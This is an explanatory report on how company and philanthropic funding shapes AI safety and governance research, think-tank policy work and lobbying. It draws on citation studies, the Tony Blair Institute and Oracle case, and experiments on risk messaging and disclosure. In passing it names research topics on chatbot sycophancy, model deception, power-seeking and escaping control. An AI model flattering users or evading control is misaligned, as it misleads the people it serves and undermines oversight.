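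Funding may not be the cause of the gap in median citations. Companies also release tools that other researchers then cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, and hire academics who are already well known. The reported correlation between funding type and citations is only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation, but that share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

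Their finding on insularity is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They measured the share of each group's references that went to papers with the same type of funding, and compared it with the average share that all three groups gave to those papers. Company-funded papers cited one another 2 percentage points more than average. The gap was larger for both publicly funded and unfunded papers, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

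Company-funded papers cited only slightly more recent work than other papers did. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and a little over five years for unfunded ones.

Scopus also lacked NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so Gnewuch and Ruas replaced it with another. The data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine what the papers concluded or which AI risks they covered.

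### Which risks company laboratories write about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on which risks get attention. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. When several institutions shared a paper, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

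To find the safety research, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "robustness", and had an OpenAI language model check the hits. That left 1,178 papers. A model then put each paper into exactly one of eight categories, going by its title and abstract. The categories were:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment, meaning getting a model to behave as people intend
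- post-deployment risks and model traits
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model did the sorting, so the exercise would be hard to repeat.

Company research was concentrated in alignment and testing, and grew fastest there. Companies published little on policy, agents, or what happens once a product is in use. Ethics and bias made up a much larger share of universities' citations than of companies'. Still, safety as a whole accounted for 16% of companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of universities'.

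The study's definition of alignment covers making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as deception and power-seeking by models. The category would therefore include both a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions, which improves a product, and a paper on whether a model might try to escape control, which concerns a possible catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' priorities partly on commercial incentives and partly on an ideology of existential risk. Their categories can't be used to check this explanation, because work produced by either motive would be labelled alignment.

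The definition of post-deployment risks includes sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, but the model had classified several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and added a keyword search for eight subjects they considered high-risk. This search produced their best-known figure, that only 4% of company papers touched any of the eight, compared with 6% of university papers.

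Those are percentages of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, and the two figures are close. The universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, so if the companies had the same priorities as the universities, they would publish about 43 papers on a subject for every 100 from the universities. The last column below applies that rate.

| Subject of the keyword search | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
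|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Accuracy (including hallucinations) | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Behaviour (persuasion, sycophancy, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The companies publish far less than expected on medicine, misinformation and finance, about as much as the universities on persuasion and auditing, and twice as much as expected on accuracy. Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, since customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, but the people harmed by misinformation may not be customers. The numbers are small, and a handful of papers more or fewer would change several rows.

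The search also caught papers that have little to do with risk. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals or clinicians, and only 26% of the papers on medicine and 18% of those on finance were safety research. The shortage of work on real-world harm is therefore worse than it appears from the 4% and 6% figures, at universities as well as companies. The universities are also an imperfect comparison with the companies, because three of the six (MIT, Stanford and Berkeley) were in Abdalla and Abdalla's sample, where about half the professors with known funding had taken company money.

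Strauss and colleagues also compared citations and found that the companies averaged 78 per paper, against 22. Figures like these depend on a few famous papers. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations was accidentally left out of the data, and all the OpenAI papers that were included have fewer than 18,000 combined.

The study covers only what companies published. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it might be holding research back for competitive reasons. A laboratory may know a lot about how its chatbot affects lonely users and publish none of it. Standards drafters rely on published research for the state of the art, so they would not see those findings.

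### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Researchers who study social media have gone further than those who study AI in comparing what authors disclose with what they received. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked at one of them, or written a paper with their staff. They counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

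An industry link was visible in 20% of the articles, while public records showed one for 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie. The true figures are probably higher, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on journal editors' CVs.

Only 21% of authors had any industry ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all company support, measured in years. Authors with three or more articles in these journals probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Editors with recent ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties.

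Bak-Coleman and colleagues combine these findings with reviewers' ties and estimate that at most one article in five was independent of "industry influence". That phrase is too strong. An author should disclose a joint paper with a Microsoft employee from four years earlier, but nobody has shown that such a tie changed an editor's decision. The estimate also assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them.

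They sorted the articles into five groups by the works they cited. In three of the groups, including the one on mental health, company ties were about as common as in the whole sample. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. That pattern would suit a company that wanted the public to blame users instead of its product. Articles with industry ties also drew about twice as much attention on average, and policy documents cited them more often.

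### The benchmark from drug trials

None of these studies measures a funding effect, because none compares the conclusions of sponsored and independent research. Medical researchers have made this comparison many times. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, drug trials are well suited to it because most declare their funders and many are similar enough to pool.

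*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the standard reference, is a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. At the first rate, if 50 in 100 independent trials favour a drug, about 64 in 100 sponsored trials will. The evidence on reported harms was too limited to draw a conclusion.

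The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Checking a single sponsored trial against a checklist would therefore usually have revealed nothing wrong. This is a reason to doubt that peer review would catch a funding effect in AI research.

There is no figure like 1.27 for AI. Calculating one would require many studies that test the same question on the same kind of system, with results that clearly either favor a sponsor or don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article gives a hint of what such studies might find. One Meta study of well-being used a lenient threshold, treating a benefit as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect.) A later study by Meta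 and academics found that people who left the platform before the 2020 US election voted for Donald Trump slightly less. The p-value was 0.015 but rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers did not count the result as an effect. It would have met the first study's threshold. The correction is good practice and nobody did anything improper, but the choice of threshold determined whether the public was told of an effect.

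### Selection or influence

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that funders choose whom to fund. A company may fund researchers who already agree with it, or the best researchers in the field, and in either case the funded work would differ from the rest even if the money changed nothing. Funding the best researchers would explain the high citation counts as well as company influence would. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that they cannot say whether a high profile attracts company ties or the ties raise the profile, nor whether companies changed researchers' priorities or backed people whose priorities already suited them.

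The Cochrane figure has the same weakness, since companies may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

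Most of the gap between sponsored and independent trials came from selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Companies also tested more effective drugs and chose weaker ones to compare them with, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes the effects of publication and drug choice.

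Oostrom's design would also work for AI research. Several teams could run the same safety test on the same model, with the developer paying some of them and a public body paying the others. If every team registered its plan beforehand, a sponsor could not quietly drop the runs it disliked.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. That would need a comparison group of similar researchers who did not move, because interests change over time anyway, and some people join a company because their interests have already changed. It would be better if a company drew lots among the qualified applicants for its grants. Only chance would then decide who got the money, so any later difference between winners and losers in their subjects or findings could be attributed to the funding. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would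 be nearly as good, but only the company has a list of those applicants.

Even if a study found that grant winners carried on exactly as before, the company could still have shifted the field by enlarging one side of it, an effect known as industrial selection. To test for this, a researcher would have to follow subjects rather than people, and see whether work on a subject grows after a company opens a grant programme for it and shrinks when the programme closes.

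### What only the companies can see

Company researchers can fairly reply to much of this that they study what only they can see. Outsiders can query a finished model but usually cannot observe its training or examine its internals, so it is natural that the people who can do so write about alignment and testing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critical of industry funding, accept that working with companies gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and they do not want a ban.

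The reply explains why companies lead on alignment, but not why they publish so little on what happens after release, where their advantage is greatest. Besides the conversation logs, only the companies have the reports of what went wrong, as Strauss and colleagues point out. They have reasons to keep these private, including their users' privacy and the risk of lawsuits. A record of a chatbot manipulating someone would help researchers, but it could also help that person sue. Publication is still possible. For example, Anthropic has described Clio, a tool for studying conversations with its chatbot without exposing individual users, although it covers people who use Anthropic's own app and leaves out business customers.

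Universities may write little about deployed systems because they cannot get the data, while companies have the data but may prefer not to write about these systems. Either reason would produce low figures like the 4% and 6%.

Needing access to models and tools also makes researchers dependent on companies that have never given them a grant. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) concludes that publishing at top language processing conferences without industry's models and tools is "becoming increasingly infeasible". Abdalla and Abdalla think that critical work on these systems is nearly impossible unless the companies allow it, and that academics who want to do good must therefore first accept a conflict of interest.

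Social media research shows how relying on companies for data can constrain researchers. Meta had to approve every experimental design in the study of the 2020 election, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an earlier scheme, researchers waited almost two years for Meta's data. After several papers had come out, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. There is no sign that Meta left them out deliberately, but the researchers had nothing to check the data against. X told some academics to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

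This kind of dependence rarely shows up in the counts. A professor funded by public grants can truthfully declare no industry funding, even if their next paper needs a company's permission to use its data. Gnewuch and Ruas's method would count that paper as publicly funded.

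## Company-backed institutes, think tanks and policy papers

Officials are more likely to read a think tank's report, with its summary and list of recommendations, than a conference paper, which few of them have time for. Companies or their founders pay for many think tank reports. Neither British nor American law requires think tanks to name their donors, so readers usually have to work out who paid for a report from records that governments collect for other reasons.

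### Tracing the money

Donors' records often help to trace an institute's funding. Most American non-profits file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, but the public copy omits their donors' names. Private foundations, through which many rich people give, must list every grant they make, so their returns may show gifts that an institute does not disclose. Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) used this method, comparing the accounts of the institute founded by Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, with the tax returns of American non-profits. These included the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle.

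| Record | What it gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns of US private foundations | Every grant, with recipient and sum | Gifts that the donor makes personally or through a company |
| Tax returns of other US non-profits | Income, spending, top salaries | Donors' names |
| British company accounts | Turnover, staff numbers, highest pay | Usually, donors' names |
| An institute's own donor list | Names, often with a range of sums | Whatever the institute chooses to leave out |
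| EU Transparency Register | Budgets and larger contributors of think tanks; a range for each company's lobbying costs | Smaller contributors, and what the money bought |
| US lobbying reports | Spending each quarter and the subjects lobbied on | Payments to think tanks |
| US election filings | Donors to political committees | The people behind non-profits that do not disclose donors |
| Leaks and interviews | Conduct, terms, internal arguments | Whatever the source did not see or did not want to pass on |

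Tax returns also arrive late. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters in established newsrooms, lists the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, as a donor of between $100,000 and $1 million. According to a late 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the gift was missing from the institute's latest return, which went only to the end of 2023.

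Organisations supply their own information to the EU's register. A think tank has to name a contributor only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of its budget. Five companies that each provide 9% of the budget can therefore fund almost half of the think tank's work without being named in its entry.

Larry Ellison gave about $45 million to a non-profit that backed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and no rule required the gift to be disclosed. The public learned of it in June 2026 because people familiar with the fundraising spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to *Larry Ellison quietly gave $45M to a pro-Trump group* (2026). Oracle later won a leading part in a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, but this does not show that the gift helped.

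### Larry Ellison and the Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change advises governments in more than 40 countries. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison gave it $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has since pledged another $218 million, and its staff grew from 200 to nearly 1,000. Its turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two well-known British think tanks, had incomes of £4.3 million, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). The institute's summary of its accounts, *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), credits a "diversified funding model" with strengthening its independence and names no donors.

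Oracle has the most at stake in the institute's work on British health data. In February 2025 Blair interviewed Ellison on stage in Dubai, where Ellison urged governments to unify their data for AI and called the data of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) "fragmented". Two weeks later the institute published a report that used the same word about the country's data infrastructure. The timing looks bad, but any influence Ellison had on the report probably came from four years of funding and contact rather than from the interview. A report like that takes months to write, and the institute had already called for easier access to NHS data the previous May.

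The institute's August 2024 paper on preparing the NHS for AI is more troubling because it favoured a donor's product over a competitor's. The institute found "good reasons" to build new digital health records on a system that Oracle, the donor's company, already ran, and called using a system from Palantir, a competitor, "a controversial option". The remark about Palantir was fair, since privacy groups had opposed its system.

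The institute also had direct access to the people making policy. In May 2024 it proposed a "single front door" to NHS data, with the data hosted outside the NHS under government control. After Labour won that summer's election, the institute's health policy director joined a government working group on a ten-year plan for the NHS, and the finished plan contained both ideas. Another employee joined the small team writing the government's AI action plan while the institute paid his salary. Documents that reporters obtained under freedom of information law confirm much of this. It makes influence plausible but not certain, because an independent review of health data had also recommended a national service in November 2024. It is also unclear whether Oracle gained, since the government is to provide most of the money for the new service and Wellcome, a medical research charity, will host it.

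Reporters interviewed 29 current and former staff of the institute, most of them anonymously. They described joint retreats with Oracle, and Oracle employees who booked meetings with them to look for sales opportunities. One former adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, who spoke on the record, had worked on vaccine delivery in Africa and said that senior colleagues dismissed warnings about unreliable power and cybersecurity. Unhappy former employees are more likely to talk to reporters, so the interviews may overstate how common such experiences were.

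The institute replied that it and Oracle are separate entities, that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other provider, and that governments alone choose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist said that donations were ring-fenced and that there was no conflict of interest. But Awo Ablo came to sit on both boards, so the two organisations are less separate than the reply suggests.

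The institute also receives company money from sources besides Ellison. In September 2026 leaked documents showed that it charged companies $25,000 a year or more to join a network that offered "networking" at party conferences and a larger role in policy debates. Members included Microsoft, Amazon and Uber, and the institute had never published the list. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"*, also counted 14 ministers due to speak at its events during that year's Labour conference. The institute said that it had broken no rules, that other organisations also use sponsors to cover the cost of events, and that it did not lobby for members. A source then alleged that one company had paid £500,000, but no other evidence supports that figure. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *Tony's minor tantrum* that, when asked about the allegation,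 the institute accused the reporters of a partisan agenda and said it would not engage with them further.

### Institutes that companies found or run

Many companies announce their gifts, so the sums are easy to find. In January 2019 Facebook said it would give $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich. The company and the university both said the institute would work independently. Readers also need the contract to judge the company's influence, since a company that can stop paying after a year has more leverage than one that has handed over the whole amount.

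The Frontier Model Forum's backers are also public, because they are its members. In October 2023 its four founding companies and several philanthropists promised more than $10 million for a fund to pay outside researchers to study and test advanced models. The Forum also publishes reports on how developers should assess dangerous capabilities. It may be pushing the field towards the tests its members already run, which would be a publicly disclosed form of industrial selection. Officials cannot judge whether those tests are the right ones just by knowing who the members are.

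Companies also employ their own economists, who can study how millions of people use a chatbot. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic downsides, and that at least two members of its economics team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work under a new chief economist.

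### Papers with company co-authors

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, has 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. It argues that the most capable models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning and spread quickly once released. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licensing. It acknowledges that licensing could reduce competition and invite regulatory capture.

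The paper's term "frontier" spread quickly. Within weeks the four companies had put it in the name of their Forum, and in November the British government held a summit on the safety of "frontier AI". Jade Leung, one of the paper's lead authors, left OpenAI for the British government's new AI safety institute at about the same time. The paper's strictest proposal, licensing, had less success. A licensing plan from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley never became law, and the companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that it "looks like picking winners".

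A note in the paper says that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by an author's employer. That is reasonable with so many contributors, but readers cannot tell whether the OpenAI authors wanted licences and the academics had doubts, or the reverse. Officials who cite such a paper as the view of independent experts give company staff some of the academics' credibility. The academics, in turn, learned from people who knew how developers build and test these models.

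### Philanthropic money and safety groups

Company critics sometimes treat philanthropy as a clean alternative, but it needs the same checks. Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risks. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico described its grants in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Among them were:

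- **Horizon Institute for Public Service.** Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first fellows, who went on to work on AI in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.
- **RAND.** This think tank received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its researcher Jeff Alstott shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.
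- **Center for Security and Emerging Technology.** This centre at Georgetown University received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, almost all its funding. Its experts have testified to Congress about existential risk. It said that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its staff concentrated on present harms.

In a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's answer, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. RAND's answer is stronger than it looks. Alstott sent out the licensing plan on 19 April, in the same month as the AI grant, so the grant can hardly have produced it. The funder more likely chose people who already thought this way, as the drug companies had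 done with Joel Morganroth.

Critics quoted by Politico went further and said that the network served AI companies. It did have links to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on its board, and RAND's chief executive was a member of the trust that helps to govern it. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz replied that any profit from the investment would go back into philanthropy, and the foundation said that its officer had no financial interest in the company. If so, personal gain explains little here. Kwak's theory that people absorb the views of their social circle fits the facts better, and a pledge to give away profits does not prevent that influence.

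Reporting in 2026 renewed the charge against Anthropic. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) linked groups that warn about AI to the company's allies. "Allies" could mean shareholders, relatives or people who merely agree with the company, so the strength of the claim depends on which is meant. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls METR, a non-profit that tests models, Anthropic's favoured evaluator. It objects that METR's head has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither fact shows that Anthropic paid METR or that METR softened a result. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it depends on the companies for that access.

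Some published totals are misleading. The conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Moskovitz's foundation at the centre of a network of donors. According to the *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the donors have pledged but not yet spent about $37.8 billion of the $43 billion. Of the $5.9 billion spent, a combined $611 million went to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so its total grants don't show how much it spends on AI.

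The *Washington Examiner* criticised the Tarbell Center after finding that its fellows' stories often suited donors worried about AI. But the stories it lists include some on deepfakes, bias, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Other critics accuse the same donors of drawing attention away from such present harms, which doesn't fit well with the newspaper's complaint. The newspaper also did not compare the fellows with reporters on the same beat whom Tarbell does not pay. The centre said that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. When its fellow at NBC News covered a dispute between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, NBC told readers about the funding.

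Philanthropic money may soon be harder to separate from company money. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If some of this reaches AI safety groups, then even if the donors are sincere, the groups' income will depend partly on the share price of a company whose products they assess.

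Both sides also pay people to carry their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on videos backed by AI safety groups. A campaign called Humans First enlisted more than 60 Trump loyalists to demand government approval of powerful models. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the campaign to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety philanthropy. Some of Trump's allies suspected that large donors were hiding behind a grassroots campaign. The non-profit arm of an industry-backed political committee ran advertisements about protecting children and jobs. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the advertisements called for standards that would let American companies win.

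### Who gains from each argument

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. On this view, warnings of extinction help those companies by making licences look necessary. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, says companies also benefit because most government work on extreme risks has been voluntary and led by industry, which has brought them closer to officials. It cites Scale AI, which worked with the US government's AI safety institute on evaluating models.

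Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies that already had vast resources, and would not affect start-ups. Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on the kind of start-up. One that builds products on another company's model would be exempt from the rules and might gain a little, but one that wanted to train a rival to the largest models would become subject to them just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Experiments can test the separate claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

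Critics of the industry make the opposite charge about talk of innovation, saying that companies describe rules as a gift to China or an obstacle to growth because they do not want to follow them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* argues that governments help by treating chief executives as impartial experts. Thirteen of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023 ran technology companies. The charge does not refute the companies' argument, since a company that would be glad to have no state laws may still be right that fifty different ones would be a nuisance.

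In October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to impose rules on the whole country (Fortune, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He added that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

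The exemption is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, because the law's heaviest duties fall on the company itself and its largest competitors. Anthropic could still have gained an advantage, since SB 53 makes large developers publish the safety policies they follow, and Anthropic had been publishing its own since 2023. Büthe and Mattli make a similar point about standards, which cost a company little when they require what it already does. But Sacks did not say what the public interest was or how SB 53 departed from it, so the accusation fails the first part of Carpenter's test. Capture is also harder to suspect because the industry was divided. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed a stricter California bill the year before.

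Most of the political money from companies and their executives has supported fewer rules or a single set of national ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and about $37 million since the start of 2024, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the November 2026 elections to super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes a contribution from Anthropic that was restricted to policy education, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. The largest committee, Leading the Future, wanted one national framework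 to override state laws. Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favoured regulation. Amodei gave $1 million to a committee on that side, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

These sums count against the view that the industry as a whole wants strict rules to keep out competitors. They fit the charge about innovation talk better. Anthropic and its donors are an exception, but the size of Anthropic's spending alone cannot show whether it wants safer AI, an advantage over OpenAI, or both.

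### What an institute would have written unpaid

Funding records can show who paid, how much and when, but not what an institute would have written without the money. Blair believes strongly in what technology can do for governments, and might have recommended much the same with far fewer staff. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020 and later argued for licensing advanced AI. But he had already published a book on the dangers of autonomous weapons in 2018, and without the grant he might have held the same opinions and written fewer papers.

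Comparing an institute's work before and after a gift can help show whether the money changed it. In 2020 the Tony Blair Institute offered technology-related support in one in five of the countries where it worked, and in 2022 in more than four in five. Ellison's large gifts began between those dates, which is consistent with an effect of the money. But the pandemic's vaccination campaigns, for which governments needed digital records, also began in that period, and there is no similar institute without such a donor to compare it with.

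Drafts would be better evidence. Two former employees told Geoghegan and Bulman that sections about risks had started to disappear from their draft reports. Comparing each draft with the final report would show the difference between what the author meant to publish and what the institute allowed. A researcher would still have to find out who made the cuts and why, since editors also cut things that are wrong or too long. Geoghegan and Bulman do not reproduce the drafts.

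## Experiments on risk messages, funding disclosure and access

No one can observe what the Tony Blair Institute would have done in the last few years without Larry Ellison's money. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives a message, a label or a request, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and statistics can estimate the size of chance differences. The experiments described here tested smaller steps that a company's influence over an AI rule might depend on: whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms, whether readers trust a finding less once they know who paid for it, and whether donations or contact with business change what officials hear. None of them randomised the influence itself.

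### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

They recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact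 would be.

The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February 2024 and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same warnings changed ratings of present harms. If the warnings distracted people from those harms, the changes should be negative.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people, US) | May 2024 (3,000 people, US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 people, US) |
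|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected their p-values for the number of tests. After the correction, only the February rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero. The May fall of 0.42 had a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June study found no such fall, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

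The May and June results for impact differ more than chance would usually explain, though. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas each June participant rated all the statements. Either difference might explain the gap, so the warnings could still have a small effect on some people or some harms.

The evidence is strong against the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry and that concern about extinction uses it up. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured what people thought in a single sitting after five headlines, so they can't show what months of such coverage would do.

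Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for a campaign on AI governance and concluded that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that appeals centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If they are right, extinction would be a poor subject for a company that wanted to distract the public.

### Whether readers discount sponsored findings

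The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model took every study at face value, but real readers may trust sponsored studies less. Medical researchers have tested this in doctors.

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published a randomised study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of how doctors respond to funding disclosures. They asked 269 internists, specialists in adult medicine, to interpret summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly assigned each trial's stated funder and its rigour, in features such as size, blinding and length of follow-up. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the study. According to *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025), doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug from an industry-funded trial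 as one from a trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

Doctors gave less credence to industry-funded trials, even large and well-designed ones. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School reported that this worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. The doctors' caution is defensible, because the standard checks for rigour did not reveal the funding effect in Cochrane's review.

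Two later trials found much less scepticism. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictitious antipsychotic, and disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they found the results. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received money from drug companies found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on their confidence.

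The doctors in Kesselheim's study may have been more sceptical because they knew its purpose. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (NEJM, 2012) notes that they had been told that the trials were invented and that the researchers were interested in funding disclosure. Someone who knows this will look for the funding line, which a busy doctor might skip.

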